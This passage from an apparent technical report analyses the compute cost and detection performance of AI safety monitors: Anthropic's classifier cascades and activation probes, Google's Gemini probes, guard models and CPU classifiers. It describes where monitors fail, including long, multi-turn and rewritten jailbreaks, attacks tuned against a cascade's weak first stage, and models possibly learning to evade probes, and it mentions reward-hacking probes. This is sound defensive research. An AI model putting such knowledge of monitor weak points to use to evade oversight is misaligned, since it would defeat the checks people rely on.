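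The two results suggest that the system with lower compute overhead was easier to break, but the comparison is weak because the target questions were different and the demo's participants got automatic feedback on every answer.

### The exchange classifier added half as much compute again

In the first step of the 2026 redesign, Anthropic replaced the separate input and output classifiers with one exchange classifier, which judges the reply in the context of the prompt. This improved detection but increased the compute needed for monitoring.

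*Constitutional Classifiers++* compares four systems. It reports their compute relative to a rebuilt version of the earlier input and output classifiers, which is set at 100. An attack counts as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets answers to more than five of eight target questions, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer.

| System | Relative compute | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 red-team queries |
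|---|---|---|
| Old input and output pair | 100 | 0.0187 |
| Exchange classifier on all traffic | 150 | 0.0089 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.0088 |
| Production system | 3.5 | 0.0051 |

The exchange classifier halved the vulnerability rate but used 50% more compute. The extra compute probably comes from a larger classifier or from reading the prompt more than once, since an exchange classifier with a cache needs to read the prompt and the reply only once each, as the old pair of classifiers did between them.

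### What a cascade costs

The next step was to run the large classifier on only a minority of exchanges, an approach known as a cascade. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* traces cascades to a 2001 system by Viola and Jones for detecting objects in images, in which a first layer that used little compute rejected most of the negative examples.

With $c_1$ and $c_2$ for the two stages' costs per exchange and $r$ for the escalation rate, the cascade formula given earlier is

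$$C = c_1 + r\,c_2$$

This takes less compute than running the second stage on every exchange only if $c_1$ is less than $(1-r)\,c_2$. If escalated exchanges are longer than average, $r$ should be their share of the tokens.

Anthropic's second stage is a classifier trained from Claude Haiku 4.5, and its first stage is an internal model about a third of the size. If the first stage escalates 10% of exchanges,

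$$C = \left(\tfrac{1}{3} + 0.1\right) c_2 = 0.43\,c_2$$

The first stage would then take 0.333/0.433 of the total, or 77%.

With such an expensive first stage, reducing the number of escalations saves very little. The next table gives the cascade's total cost as a percentage of the cost of running the second stage on everything:

| First stage's cost relative to the second | 10% escalated | 5.5% escalated | 1% escalated |
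|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 43% | 39% | 34% |
| One tenth | 20% | 15.5% | 11% |
| Almost nothing | 10% | 5.5% | 1% |

A cascade runs its first stage on every exchange, so if that stage is a third of the size of the full classifier, the cascade uses at least a third as much compute, however few exchanges it escalates. To reduce compute further, Anthropic needed a first stage that used much less of it.

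A cascade can also miss attacks that the large classifier would have caught, because the second stage never sees what the first one lets through. The red-teaming rates show no sign of this (0.0088 for the cascade and 0.0089 for the exchange classifier). In their 2025 re-use study, Cunningham and colleagues found that a cascade sometimes did slightly better than its second stage alone. They think this is because the two stages make different mistakes, so the first removes some harmless cases that the second would have flagged. They also warn that the advantage may disappear once attackers look for prompts that reliably get past the weaker stage.

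### A probe as the first stage

The production system's first stage is an activation probe, which adds almost no compute. Cunningham and colleagues had shown in the re-use study that using a probe as the first stage could reduce a cascade's compute more than tenfold with little loss of accuracy, though they hadn't tested the probe against attackers targeting it.

The probe scores the exchange continuously as Claude writes. If the score exceeds a threshold, the Haiku 4.5 classifier reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores:

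$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Each *z* is a monitor's raw score before conversion to a probability. Reusing the probe's score at the second stage takes no extra compute, and it improves detection because the probe and the classifier share fewer mistakes than two separate classifiers do. Of the combinations that Anthropic tested on stored jailbreak attempts, a probe with the Haiku classifier missed the fewest attacks. The two external classifiers together missed more and used more compute.

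In a trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic. Since $c_1$ is close to zero, the compute needed is now roughly $r\,c_2$, so halving the escalation rate would halve it. In the earlier cascade, halving a 10% rate would have reduced compute by only 12%.

### How much came from newer models and pipeline work

The two-stage cascade also had updated classifiers and a more efficient serving pipeline, so its design accounts for only part of the fall from 150 to 27.8. The cascade formula gives an estimate of how much each change contributed. If the cascade escalated 10% of exchanges, 27.8 equals 0.433 $c_2$, and running the Haiku 4.5 classifier on all traffic would take about 64 units of compute on the same scale. The original exchange classifier took 150 for the same job, so newer models and pipeline work reduced the compute by a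 factor of about 2.3.

| Change | Calculation | Relative compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original exchange classifier on all traffic | Published figure | 150 |
| Newer models and pipeline work | 27.8 ÷ 0.433 | 64 |
| First stage a third of the size, 10% escalated | 0.433 × 64 | 27.8 |
| Probe replaces the first stage | 0.10 × 64 | 6.4 |
| Escalation rate falls to 5.5% | 0.055 × 64 | 3.5 |

The last row matches the published figure for the production system. The calculation didn't use that figure, so the match is good evidence that the estimate of 64 and the 10% assumption behind it are about right.

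Compute fell by a factor of about 43 from the exchange classifier to the production system. Newer models and pipeline work contributed a factor of 2.3, and checking only 5.5% of traffic with the large classifier contributed a factor of 18. If Anthropic had kept the original exchange classifier as the second stage, the production system's compute would be about 8 on this scale, a 12-fold reduction from the old pair instead of the 29-fold reduction Anthropic achieved.

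*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports a roughly 40-fold reduction in compute, but that is relative to the exchange classifier, which used the most compute of the four systems. The reduction is 29-fold relative to the old pair and 8-fold relative to the two-stage cascade.

The paper also reports a 100-fold saving in compute from a test on stored red-teaming exchanges, in which a probe and the Haiku classifier together let fewer attacks through than the Haiku classifier alone. The saving is relative to running the Haiku classifier on all traffic, so it implies an escalation rate of about 1%. At the production trial's escalation rate of 5.5%, the saving is 18-fold.

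### The 1% is for a larger guarded model

Anthropic states that the production system would add roughly 1% to the compute of Claude Opus 4.0. The 23.7% and 1% figures are for different guarded models and probably different classifiers, so the 24-fold ratio between them is close to the measured 29-fold saving largely by coincidence.

The old pair of classifiers in the 2026 comparison was probably larger than the 2025 Haiku classifiers behind the 23.7% figure. If the production system adds 1% to Opus 4.0's compute and uses 3.5% as much compute as the old pair, the old pair would add 29%, or 14% if Anthropic rounded the 1% up from 0.5%. At list prices, Opus 4.0 cost five times as much as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the Haiku classifiers would add about 5% to it, or 12% if Opus takes only twice as much compute as Sonnet. The old pair may not have been larger if Anthropic's count of compute includes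 something that prices don't reflect.

For Sonnet 4.5, the 1% overhead would be 5% if Opus 4.0 takes five times as much compute as Sonnet 4.5, in line with their prices, and 2% if it takes twice as much. An overhead of 2% to 5% is far below 23.7%, but a developer with a mid-sized model should expect more than 1%.

### How strong the red-teaming evidence is

Red-teamers found one high-risk vulnerability in the production system in about 198,000 attempts. With only one event, the 95% confidence interval for the vulnerability rate runs from about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand attempts, which includes the rates of the other three systems. The evidence that the production system is harder to break than the old pair is therefore weak. However, the red-teaming took an estimated 1,736 hours, and the one successful attack took 30 hours to find, longer than the first success against any of the other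 systems.

Anthropic also changed the red-teaming exercise for the cascade and the production system. It replaced four of the eight target questions, raised the top reward to $35,000, and gave participants practice questions with the marking criteria. The extra help and money should have made participants more likely to find vulnerabilities, but the new questions could have been harder or easier than the ones they replaced.

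The production system also refused slightly more traffic than the cascade (0.050% versus 0.036%), so a stricter threshold may explain some of its lower rate. The fall in compute is much better established than the improvement in detection, because it follows from the escalation rate over a month of real traffic.

### Classifiers on later models

When Anthropic deployed Constitutional Classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it described the compute overhead only as moderate. It has since kept the 2026 design for more capable models. SC Media reports that the cybersecurity safeguards on Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, also screen the model's activations first and then use a second-stage classifier to make the final decision. According to SecurityWeek, an external bug bounty of more than 1,000 hours found no universal jailbreak. When a way around one safeguard was later reported, Anthropic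 trained an improved classifier to block it.

The 1% figure may not hold for Fable 5's biology safeguards, because they cover much more than weapons. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) doesn't report compute overhead, but it explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, then rewrote the constitution and retrained the classifier to allow more of them. If a second-stage classifier makes every final decision, the escalation rate can't be lower than the share of traffic the system blocks. In the 2025 trial, that minimum was 0.05%, far below the actual escalation rate of 5.5%. The minimum could be much higher for a safeguard that blocks a whole field, especially on a service that many biologists use.

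Covering more fields also adds second-stage compute. If biology and cybersecurity each had a separate second-stage classifier as large as the 2026 one, and each probe escalated 5.5% of traffic, the overhead would double. One classifier trained to cover both would use less compute whenever both probes escalated the same exchange.

Blocking requests on Fable 5 also uses compute. When a biology classifier flags a request, the system sends it to Claude Opus 5, a less capable model, which has to process the prompt again. If the flag comes partway through a reply, the compute Fable 5 has already used on that reply is wasted. The overhead formula excludes both because they are compute for running guarded models. Anthropic's August 2026 update reduced these biology-related switches by about 85%, so it also removed most of this extra compute.

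## Activation probes that reuse the guarded model's own computation

An activation probe needs very little compute because the guarded model has already done nearly all the computation needed to interpret the text. A simple probe can add as little as 0.001% to the guarded model's operations. Training the probe, making it work on long prompts and rechecking what it flags all take much more compute than running it.

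### What a linear probe calculates

After each layer, the guarded model represents every token as a list of *d* numbers, its activations, where *d* is the model's width. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results:

$$s_t = w^\top h_t + b$$

Here $h_t$ is the list of activations for token *t*, $w$ is the probe's list of weights and $b$ is a constant. A higher score $s_t$ means the text is more likely to be harmful. To find $w$ and $b$, developers run the guarded model on labelled examples, collect its activations and fit a logistic regression.

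A probe does one multiplication and one addition per activation, so it performs 2*d* operations per token on one layer and 2*Ld* on all *L* layers. Each layer of the guarded model has about 12*d*² parameters, and the probe has *d* weights per layer. A probe on every layer therefore adds about 1/(12*d*) of the model's own compute, and this fraction shrinks as models get wider.

Google's published configuration for its open model Gemma 3 27B lists 62 layers and a width of 5,376. A linear probe on every layer takes 2 × 62 × 5,376 operations per token, or about 667,000. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters takes 8 billion operations per token, 12,000 times as many. Gemma itself takes about 54 billion, so probing every layer adds 0.0012% to its compute.

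One published version of this comparison gives the probe's compute as about 377,000 operations. That is too low for Gemma 3 27B, though it would match a model with 46 layers of width 4,096. The error hardly matters, because the probe's compute is negligible either way.

### Turning token scores into one verdict

A probe scores every token, and the developer has to combine those scores into one score for the prompt. This step takes almost no compute, but it largely determines whether the probe works on long prompts.

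The simplest method is to average the scores. Suppose a 10,000-token prompt has 20 harmful tokens that score 5 each, while the rest score −1. The average is −0.99, almost the same as for a harmless prompt. An exponential moving average (EMA) probe instead keeps a running score that gives most weight to recent tokens, and uses the highest value it reaches:

$$\text{EMA}_t = \alpha\, s_t + (1-\alpha)\,\text{EMA}_{t-1}$$

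With α = 0.5, the running score in this example climbs from −1 to 4.8 within five harmful tokens.

An attention probe learns which tokens to weight most heavily. It gives each token an importance $q^\top y_t$ and a value $v^\top y_t$, where $y_t$ is the activations after a small neural network has processed them, and calculates a weighted average:

$$f = \frac{\sum_t \exp(q^\top y_t)\; v^\top y_t}{\sum_t \exp(q^\top y_t)}$$

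Most attention probes have several such pairs of *q* and *v*, called heads, and add up their results. A MultiMax probe drops the weighting and takes the highest value for each head. A rolling attention probe calculates the weighted average within every run of ten tokens and takes the highest of those averages.

### Anthropic's comparison of probes and classifiers

In their 2025 re-use study, Cunningham and colleagues compared probes with separate classifiers trained from smaller models in the same family as the guarded model. They trained both on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which asked for information about biological weapons. The harmful test prompts were about 4,000 disguised versions of dangerous questions and 2,500 jailbreaks from earlier red-teaming.

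| Monitor | Overhead used in the study | Detection, compared with separate classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average score | 0.1% | Worse than a classifier with 0.6% overhead |
| Linear probe, EMA | 0.1% | Between classifiers with 2% and 9% overhead |
| Suffix probe | 3% | Between classifiers with 2% and 9% overhead |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% | About level with a classifier with 25% overhead |

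The 0.1% and 4.25% figures are illustrative because Anthropic keeps the model's design confidential. The true overhead of the linear probes is probably far below 0.1%, since the formula 1/(12*d*) gives 0.1% only when the model's width, *d*, is about 80.

A suffix probe appends a question about biological harm to the prompt and reads the activations at the last token. The guarded model has to process the question every time, because text that comes after the user's can't be cached. Cunningham and colleagues' question is about 100 words, or roughly 130 tokens. It adds 0.7% to the compute for an exchange of 20,000 tokens, but 9% for one of 1,500. The 9% is slightly more than an 8-billion-parameter guard adds to a 100-billion-parameter model.

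The EMA probe detected about as much without a question. A question may still be worth its compute when labelled examples are scarce. Tillman and Mossing's *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) reports that a question improves probes most when there is little training data or when the test data differs from it.

The last monitor in the table also appends the question, but uses a retrained copy of the guarded model's final layer to answer it. It shares all the earlier layers with the guarded model. Cunningham and colleagues also tried retraining the last 2, 4, 8 and 16 layers, but found no clear improvement despite the extra compute.

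The comparison may favour the probes for two reasons. The red-teamers had been attacking other Claude models and didn't know about the probes. The small classifiers had each been trained on an amount of data proportional to their size, and training them for longer could improve their detection without increasing their runtime compute.

### The Gemini study

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* is the most detailed public test of probes. In it, a Google DeepMind team tried to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, which is hard because attackers and defenders ask similar questions, such as where the weak points in some code are. The team's findings informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini for its users.

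The team trained the probes on 3,175 examples, nearly all of them short prompts, using activations from one layer in the middle of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The tests included much that the probes had not seen in training:

- harmless coding requests attached to whole code repositories, averaging more than 900,000 tokens
- attacks hidden at the start, near the end or at the very end of similarly long prompts
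- known jailbreaks applied to harmful requests
- attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories, which the team calls adaptive red teaming.

For comparison, the team gave three Gemini models written instructions and had them classify the same prompts. It also had AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses a language model to write and improve programs, generate and test about 2,500 probe designs. All figures in the table are percentages:

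| Monitor | Harmless short prompts flagged | Harmless long prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Jailbreaks missed | Rewritten attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3 | 0.7 | 8.6 | 6.1 | 13.5 | 8.7 | 20.7 | 2.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2 | 0.2 | 16.0 | 13.4 | 20.9 | 10.6 | 33.9 | 2.21 |
| Attention probe, trained on long prompts | 0.6 | 1.2 | 9.4 | 1.3 | 29.3 | 3.3 | 35.5 | 2.38 |
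| AlphaEvolve's probe | 0.1 | 1.7 | 9.7 | 4.8 | 32.1 | 11.3 | 27.6 | 2.53 |
| Rolling attention probe | 0.7 | 1.2 | 8.6 | 3.0 | 26.3 | 2.4 | 42.5 | 2.64 |
| Attention probe | 0.3 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 87.9 | 35.9 | 2.4 | 43.4 | 3.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.7 | 0.2 | 11.4 | 55.4 | 27.4 | 10.6 | 41.8 | 3.71 |
| Linear probe, average score | 1.1 | 0.5 | 13.7 | 99.1 | 63.3 | 70.5 | 47.6 | 6.18 |
| Linear probe, EMA | 1.0 | 13.6 | 11.4 | 1.7 | 5.4 | 3.0 | 14.2 | 8.63 |

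The rolling attention probe, which the team selected for further experiments, takes less than a ten-thousandth of the compute used when Flash classifies the prompt. It caught more jailbreaks and long attacks than Flash, but missed twice as many rewritten and multi-turn attacks. In the paper's table, one variant of this probe has a weighted error of 2.50%, higher than Flash's and Pro's, which contradicts the claim in the text that the variant outperformed all the language models.

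The weighted error combines the columns above with results on harmless questions about cybersecurity. The paper gives a weight of 50 to false positives on ordinary traffic, 5 to missed attacks and 2 to false positives on the cybersecurity questions. However, the errors in the table match a weight of 2 for missed attacks. With the stated weight of 5, the error would be about 3.1% for Flash and 4.2% for both Pro and the rolling attention probe, which would put the probe further behind Flash than it is in the table.

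### How much the error bars allow

The differences among the best probes are too small to rank them. The team trained each design 100 times from different random starting points and kept the version that did best on separate validation data. When the team simulated repeating this process, the rolling attention probe beat AlphaEvolve's in 51% of cases, and both almost always beat the linear probes.

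Comparisons between probes and language models are less certain. The error bars for a probe show how much its result would vary with another 100 training runs, while those for a language model show only the uncertainty from having a limited number of test prompts. Probe results have that uncertainty too, but their error bars leave it out. Some test sets also seem small. Every published rate for harmless multi-turn security conversations is a multiple of 1/61, which suggests the set has only 61 of them. One more false positive would then raise the rate by 1.6 percentage points.

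### A cascade that beats Flash

The team's best results came from a cascade with two thresholds. The system treats a prompt as harmless if the probe's score is below the lower threshold and as harmful if it is above the upper one. Flash classifies only the prompts in between.

The team chose the thresholds by starting with Flash classifying every prompt, then reassigning prompts to the probe, beginning with the highest and lowest scores. At each step, the team reassigned prompts from whichever end added less error per Flash call avoided. Sometimes the error fell because the probe correctly classified prompts that Flash had misclassified.

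The resulting cascade had a lower error than Flash alone and used about one fiftieth of the compute. The error bars overlap, so the improvement in accuracy may not be real.

The paper is less clear about how many prompts go to Flash, giving 8% in one place and about 3% in another for the version with the lowest error. Either share would take more than one-fiftieth of the compute if all prompts were the same length. The one-fiftieth figure may come from a version that sends fewer prompts to Flash, or the prompts sent may be shorter than average.

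Flash was also a better second stage than the larger Pro at every cost level, even though the team didn't count the cost of Pro's hidden reasoning.

### Collecting activations and retraining

The compute used per token doesn't include the work of building a probe. Developers first have to run the guarded model on the training examples and save its activations, which take up far more space than the text. *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes doing this for the trillion-parameter model Kimi K2 Thinking. Saving one layer's activations for 3 billion tokens took about 33 terabytes after compression, or 11 kilobytes per token. Sixty layers would take about 2 petabytes.

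The main difficulty was moving the data without slowing down the model. Goodfire first copies activations to a spare area of the accelerator's memory, then moves them to the main processor in the background. A server with eight accelerators processes 14,000 tokens a second this way, so ten servers can finish the job in six hours. A simpler approach on the same hardware would take nearly a week.

Goodfire needed that much data to train a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts activations into a long list of features, most of which are zero for any given token. Training an ordinary probe takes far less data. If Cunningham and colleagues' 70,000 training prompts average 1,000 tokens, one of Goodfire's servers could process them in under 90 minutes.

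Developers have to retrain a probe for each new model because the probe's weights apply to one model's activations. The same activation value can represent something different in another model. A guard model reads text, so it can keep working when the guarded model changes. Retraining a probe takes little compute compared with serving a popular model, but it takes staff time, and every new version needs testing before launch.

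Training can also affect how well a probe works later. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* notes that neither Anthropic's nor Google DeepMind's work addresses the possibility that reinforcement learning teaches a model to evade its probes. If that happens, developers may have to retrain probes more often, or may find that retraining doesn't help.

A monitor that runs during live use can avoid most data transfer by computing its score on the accelerator that already holds the activations. At two bytes per number, the activations from all 62 of Gemma's layers take up 667 kilobytes per token, while the score takes up only a few bytes. Goodfire's throughput figures cover only prompt reading, and its system doesn't support a common technique for speeding up generation, so the figures don't measure how much collecting activations would slow down replies.

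### Monitoring without access to the guarded model

Attaching a probe requires access to the guarded model's activations. Developers have this access to their own models, and Anthropic already uses a probe as the first stage of its production system. OpenAI's monitoring also starts with probes, according to BusinessToday's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. A business that uses someone else's model through an online service normally receives only text.

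Such a business can run a second, open model on the same text and attach the probe to that. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes such a system, which looks for personal information in text handled by Rakuten's AI agents. Goodfire says its probes are 10 to 500 times cheaper than asking a language model to judge the text, with similar accuracy.

Those savings are relative to language-model judges. Compared with no monitor, the second model adds compute because it has to process all the text. An 8-billion-parameter model beside a 100-billion-parameter one adds 8% to the operations, as a guard of that size would. The probe is still faster than the guard because it doesn't have to generate a label. If the probe reads only a middle layer, the second model can stop there, which reduces the overhead to about 4%.

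Goodfire found that probes on the features of a sparse autoencoder generalized much better from synthetic to real data than other probes. Computing all 65,536 features from activations of width 4,096 adds about 540 million operations per token, or 3.4% of what an 8-billion-parameter model uses. A probe that needs only a few of the features can skip most of these operations.

### Very long inputs

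A probe's own compute remains negligible on long prompts. It performs the same number of operations for every token, while the guarded model's attention step takes more as the context grows, so the probe's share falls. This is also true of an attention probe, even though it compares all the tokens, because it keeps only two running totals for each head, the numerator and denominator in the formula above. Each new token adds one term to each total.

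Accuracy is a bigger problem. In the Gemini study, the ordinary attention probe missed 88% of the long attacks and the averaging linear probe missed 99%, probably because hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens outweighed the harmful ones. Probes that take the highest score are prone to flagging harmless prompts instead, since a high score is more likely to occur by accident in a longer prompt. One MultiMax probe with 20 heads caught every long attack but flagged 82% of harmless long prompts.

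Training on long prompts solved this for the attention probe, but *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* reports that it raised the cost of training 22-fold. At Gemma's width, one layer's activations for a 900,000-token prompt fill nearly 10 gigabytes, so the team couldn't fit the whole training set in its accelerators' memory and had to keep swapping data in and out. The rolling attention probe and AlphaEvolve's probe came close to the same accuracy when trained only on short prompts. The higher cost matters most when developers want to try many designs, since training 2,500 of them on long prompts would cost as much as training 55,000 on short ones.

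Long prompts also increase the compute used by each false positive, because the second stage has to read the whole prompt again. Suppose 1% of prompts have 900,000 tokens and the rest have 1,000. The long prompts then contain 90% of all tokens. If a cascade sends every prompt its probe flags to a guard with 8% overhead, then at the false positive rates in the table, the second stage adds about 0.1% overhead with the rolling attention probe and 1% with the EMA probe. The two probes use almost no compute, so nearly all of the tenfold difference comes from false positives on long prompts.

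### Many probes at once

Developers may want a separate probe for each kind of harm. Probes already exist for biological weapons, cyberattacks and personal information, and Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for reward hacking, in which a model cheats to get a high score on a task. Adding more probes increases compute only slowly. A thousand linear probes, each applied to every layer of Gemma 3 27B, would add 1.2% to the model's compute.

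The probes in the Gemini study are larger because most first pass the activations through a small neural network. At Gemma's width, a probe with this network and ten heads takes about 1.1 million operations per token, so a thousand separate probes would add 2% overhead. If they shared one network and differed only in their heads, the overhead would fall to about 0.01%. Sharing would probably reduce accuracy somewhat, since the network could no longer specialise in one kind of harm.

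The compute overhead of suffix probes grows much faster if each probe needs its own question. Ten questions of 130 tokens add 1,300 tokens to every prompt, an 87% overhead on a 1,500-token exchange. One question about all ten harms would avoid most of that overhead, though it might not work as well.

With ordinary probes, the second stage becomes the main source of overhead. Suppose each probe sends 5.5% of traffic to a guard that would add 8% overhead if it checked all traffic. With one probe, the second stage adds 0.44% overhead. Ten probes that make mistakes independently would together flag 43% of traffic, raising the overhead to 3.5% even if a single guard can check for all ten harms. Stricter thresholds would reduce this overhead, but each probe would miss more attacks.

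## How monitor size trades against detection

A larger monitor usually detects more than a smaller one, but how much more depends on the false positive rate at which researchers compare them. Published guard models with 8 billion parameters score only around two F1 points higher than those with about 1 billion. The gap can be wider at a low false positive rate, where one of Meta's classifiers misses 2.5% of attacks and another a quarter of its size misses 11.3%.

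### The cost-detection curve

A cost-detection curve gives the highest detection rate a developer can get for each amount of monitoring compute, with the false positive rate capped at a fixed value α:

$$D_\alpha(c) = \max_m \{\,\text{detection}(m) : \text{cost}(m) \le c,\ \text{false positives}(m) \le \alpha\,\}$$

Here *m* ranges over every monitor, or combination of monitors, that the developer could run. The curve never falls as the budget *c* grows, because a developer with more compute can keep using the smaller monitor. A single large monitor can still lie below the curve, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did when the smaller Flash matched it.

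Researchers often report the AUC instead, which is the chance that a random harmful case scores higher than a random harmless one. It averages over all possible thresholds, and a live service could use hardly any of them. Meta's Prompt Guard models, small classifiers that look for jailbreaks and for malicious instructions hidden in text, show how misleading this can be. According to Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M*, the company tested them on a private benchmark built from different datasets than the training data. *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M* gives these results for English:

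| Classifier | Parameters | AUC | Detection at 1% false positives | Latency (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 1 | 86 million | 0.987 | 21.2% | 92.4 |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger | 86 million | 0.998 | 97.5% | 92.4 |
| Prompt Guard 2, smaller | 22 million | 0.995 | 88.7% | 19.3 |

The smaller second-generation model misses 4.5 times as many attacks as the larger one, and the first-generation model misses about 30 times as many, although all three AUCs look excellent. The first-generation model is as big as the larger second-generation model, so better training made far more difference here than size did. Meta's *prompt guard* calls the smaller model's attack-prevention rate "slightly lower" and recommends the model to developers with limited resources who need only English.

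Comparing monitors at a fixed false positive rate can also change which one performs better. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) compares probes with language models at detecting conversations that could have serious consequences. The probes had a higher AUC than a prompted Llama-3.1-8B, but Llama detected more of these conversations at a 1% false positive rate. At that rate, the best probe detected 43% of them and the best language model 55%, so the paper advises against using either alone where false positives affect users directly.

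F1 scores can also hide a large difference in false alarms. In *Exstill* (2026), a vendor's paper, two 4-billion-parameter guards score within a point of each other on every F1 average. On a false-alarm test, Polyglot-DC2-Guard flags 9.8% of the items and Qwen3Guard flags more than twice as many.

How strict the cap should be depends on what happens after a flag. *ScopeJudge* (2026) covers monitors for AI agents that do security testing. There, the agent carries out any violation the monitor misses, while a false alarm only sends a legitimate action to a person for approval. The paper recommends one setting for developers who want high detection at low cost and another for those who want as much detection as possible without overwhelming reviewers with false alarms.

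### Size comparisons within guard families

Comparing sizes within one family removes some of the differences in training. Liu and colleagues' test of RealGuard includes three families at several sizes. The scores are F1 averaged over three tasks (judging prompts, judging replies and recognising refusals), and Qwen3Guard is on its loose setting:

| Family | Smallest | Middle | 8 billion | Latency, smallest to largest (ms) |
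|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 83.0 (0.6 billion) | 84.5 (4 billion) | 84.5 | 33 to 64 |
| GuardReasoner | 81.7 (1 billion) | 82.5 (3 billion) | 84.0 | 425 to 792 |
| RealGuard | 82.9 (1 billion) | 84.3 (3 billion) | 84.9 | 27 to 57 |

Multiplying a monitor's parameters by 8 to 13 adds 1.5 to 2.3 points to its detection score. Operations per token rise by the same factor, but latency only about doubles, because fixed delays take up much of the time and the chip is far from fully used. Qwen3Guard does no better with 8 billion parameters than with 4 billion. Liu and colleagues found that the 3-billion-parameter RealGuard scored higher than the 8-billion-parameter version on WildJailbreak, a set of jailbreaks (97.5 against 95.7).

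*TRACE* (2026), a benchmark that tests guards on the written reasoning and final answers of reasoning models, finds a more consistent benefit from size. The 8-billion-parameter PolyGuard beat the 0.5-billion version at every stage. The benchmark also compares two guards trained from the same 8-billion-parameter model. YuFeng-XGuard, trained on 2.8 million examples, scored higher than Qwen3Guard, trained on 1.19 million. This is only weak evidence for adding training data instead of parameters, because the advantage may be specific to the kind of text in *TRACE*. In Liu and colleagues' tests, YuFeng-XGuard scored 80.2 on prompts, 3.5 points below Qwen3Guard's loose setting, and the two were level on replies.

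None of these family comparisons holds the false positive rate constant. *TRACE* reports that several guards, including Llama Guard 3 and 4, rarely flag safe text but miss a lot of unsafe text. A bigger guard with a stricter default threshold could look worse than a smaller one but catch more unsafe text when both are set to the same false positive rate.

### Classifiers that run on ordinary processors

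Some classifiers are small enough to run on an ordinary processor, without an accelerator. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compares several of these against small neural networks that run on a graphics processor (GPU). The two most relevant here are a support vector machine (SVM), which adds up learned weights for words and phrases, and LightGBM, which combines many small decision trees. Both use only counts of words or word fragments and simple features such as the share of capital letters.

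The tests used three kinds of attack. The familiar attacks came from the same nine public collections as the training data. For the new attacks, the researchers trained on four collections and tested on the other five. The disguised attacks were familiar ones with letters swapped for digits, misspellings and invisible characters. The false positive rates in the table follow from the published precision, detection rates and test-set sizes, so they are approximate:

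| Classifier | Price per million prompts | Familiar: detected / false positives | New: detected / false positives | Disguised: detected / false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | $0.17 | 96% / 3% | 27% / 7% | 91% / 11% |
| LightGBM | $2.77 | 96% / 3% | 26% / 3% | 94% / 5% |
| Mamba-130M (GPU) | $6.80 | 96% / 4% | 98% / 41% | 94% / 11% |
| DeBERTa-v3 (GPU) | $7.68 | 96% / 4% | 48% / 19% | 86% / 80% |
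| Gemma-2-2B (GPU) | $13.54 | 97% / 3% | 67% / 22% | 56% / 8% |

On familiar attacks, a monitor that costs eighty times as much detects only one or two percentage points more, at about the same false positive rate. The word-counting classifiers also perform well on disguised attacks, on which Gemma and DeBERTa perform badly. However, the word-counting classifiers miss nearly three-quarters of new attacks, because words that never appeared in training carry almost no weight.

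Majhi and colleagues identify Mamba-130M, a compact language model, as the only classifier that handles all three. It scores 98% on new attacks, but it also wrongly flags about 41% of harmless prompts. Only 100 of the nearly 3,300 prompts in that test are harmless, so a classifier that flagged everything would get an F1 of 0.985, slightly above Mamba's 0.981. Mamba's training data may also help its score. The study appears to have used the same trained version in all the tests, and Gemma's F1 on these attacks rises from 0.795 to 0.997 when its training data includes prompts from the same five collections.

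The prices are rough too. Majhi and colleagues timed the CPU classifiers on a 32-core server and the others on an A100 GPU, but calculated costs from the hourly rates of smaller rented machines. They also sent one prompt at a time, which makes GPU costs look higher than they would be on a busy service that batches requests. The SVM would still be far cheaper than Gemma after any reasonable correction. But every classifier in the study has a false positive rate of around 3% or more on familiar attacks. Anthropic uses a rate of 0.1% to set its thresholds, and the ranking at that rate could be quite different.

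### Longer thinking and more reasoning to read

A developer can use extra compute for longer reasoning instead of a larger monitor. Liu and colleagues trained each RealGuard from the GuardReasoner of the same size, so comparing the two is a fairly direct test of what a long rationale adds. RealGuard replaces the written rationale with only a few hidden steps, yet its mean F1 is 1.0 to 1.8 points higher. This suggests that most of the rationale wasn't needed for the verdict, but it doesn't show that writing less improves a guard, because RealGuard also had additional training.

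A small monitor that reasons before answering can use less compute than a larger one that answers directly, but take longer to respond. On a 1,500-token exchange, the 1-billion-parameter GuardReasoner performs about 3.6 trillion operations, including its written reasoning, while an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard that answers directly performs about 24 trillion. Yet in Liu and colleagues' timings, GuardReasoner took nearly seven times as long (425 milliseconds against 64), and it scored 2.8 points lower.

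The other way to give a monitor more information is to let it read the guarded model's reasoning, often called its chain of thought. This takes more compute the longer the reasoning is. In the earlier example with 5,000 tokens of hidden reasoning, reading the reasoning raises the guard's overhead from 1.8% to 8%.

Reading a model's reasoning helps only if the reasoning contains what the monitor needs and the monitor can follow it. OpenAI researchers call this combination monitorability. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that skips writing 2 × 2 = 4 during a long multiplication, which a monitor can still follow if it knows that fact. The example suggests a drawback of small monitors, since the guarded model has to spell out more when the monitor knows less.

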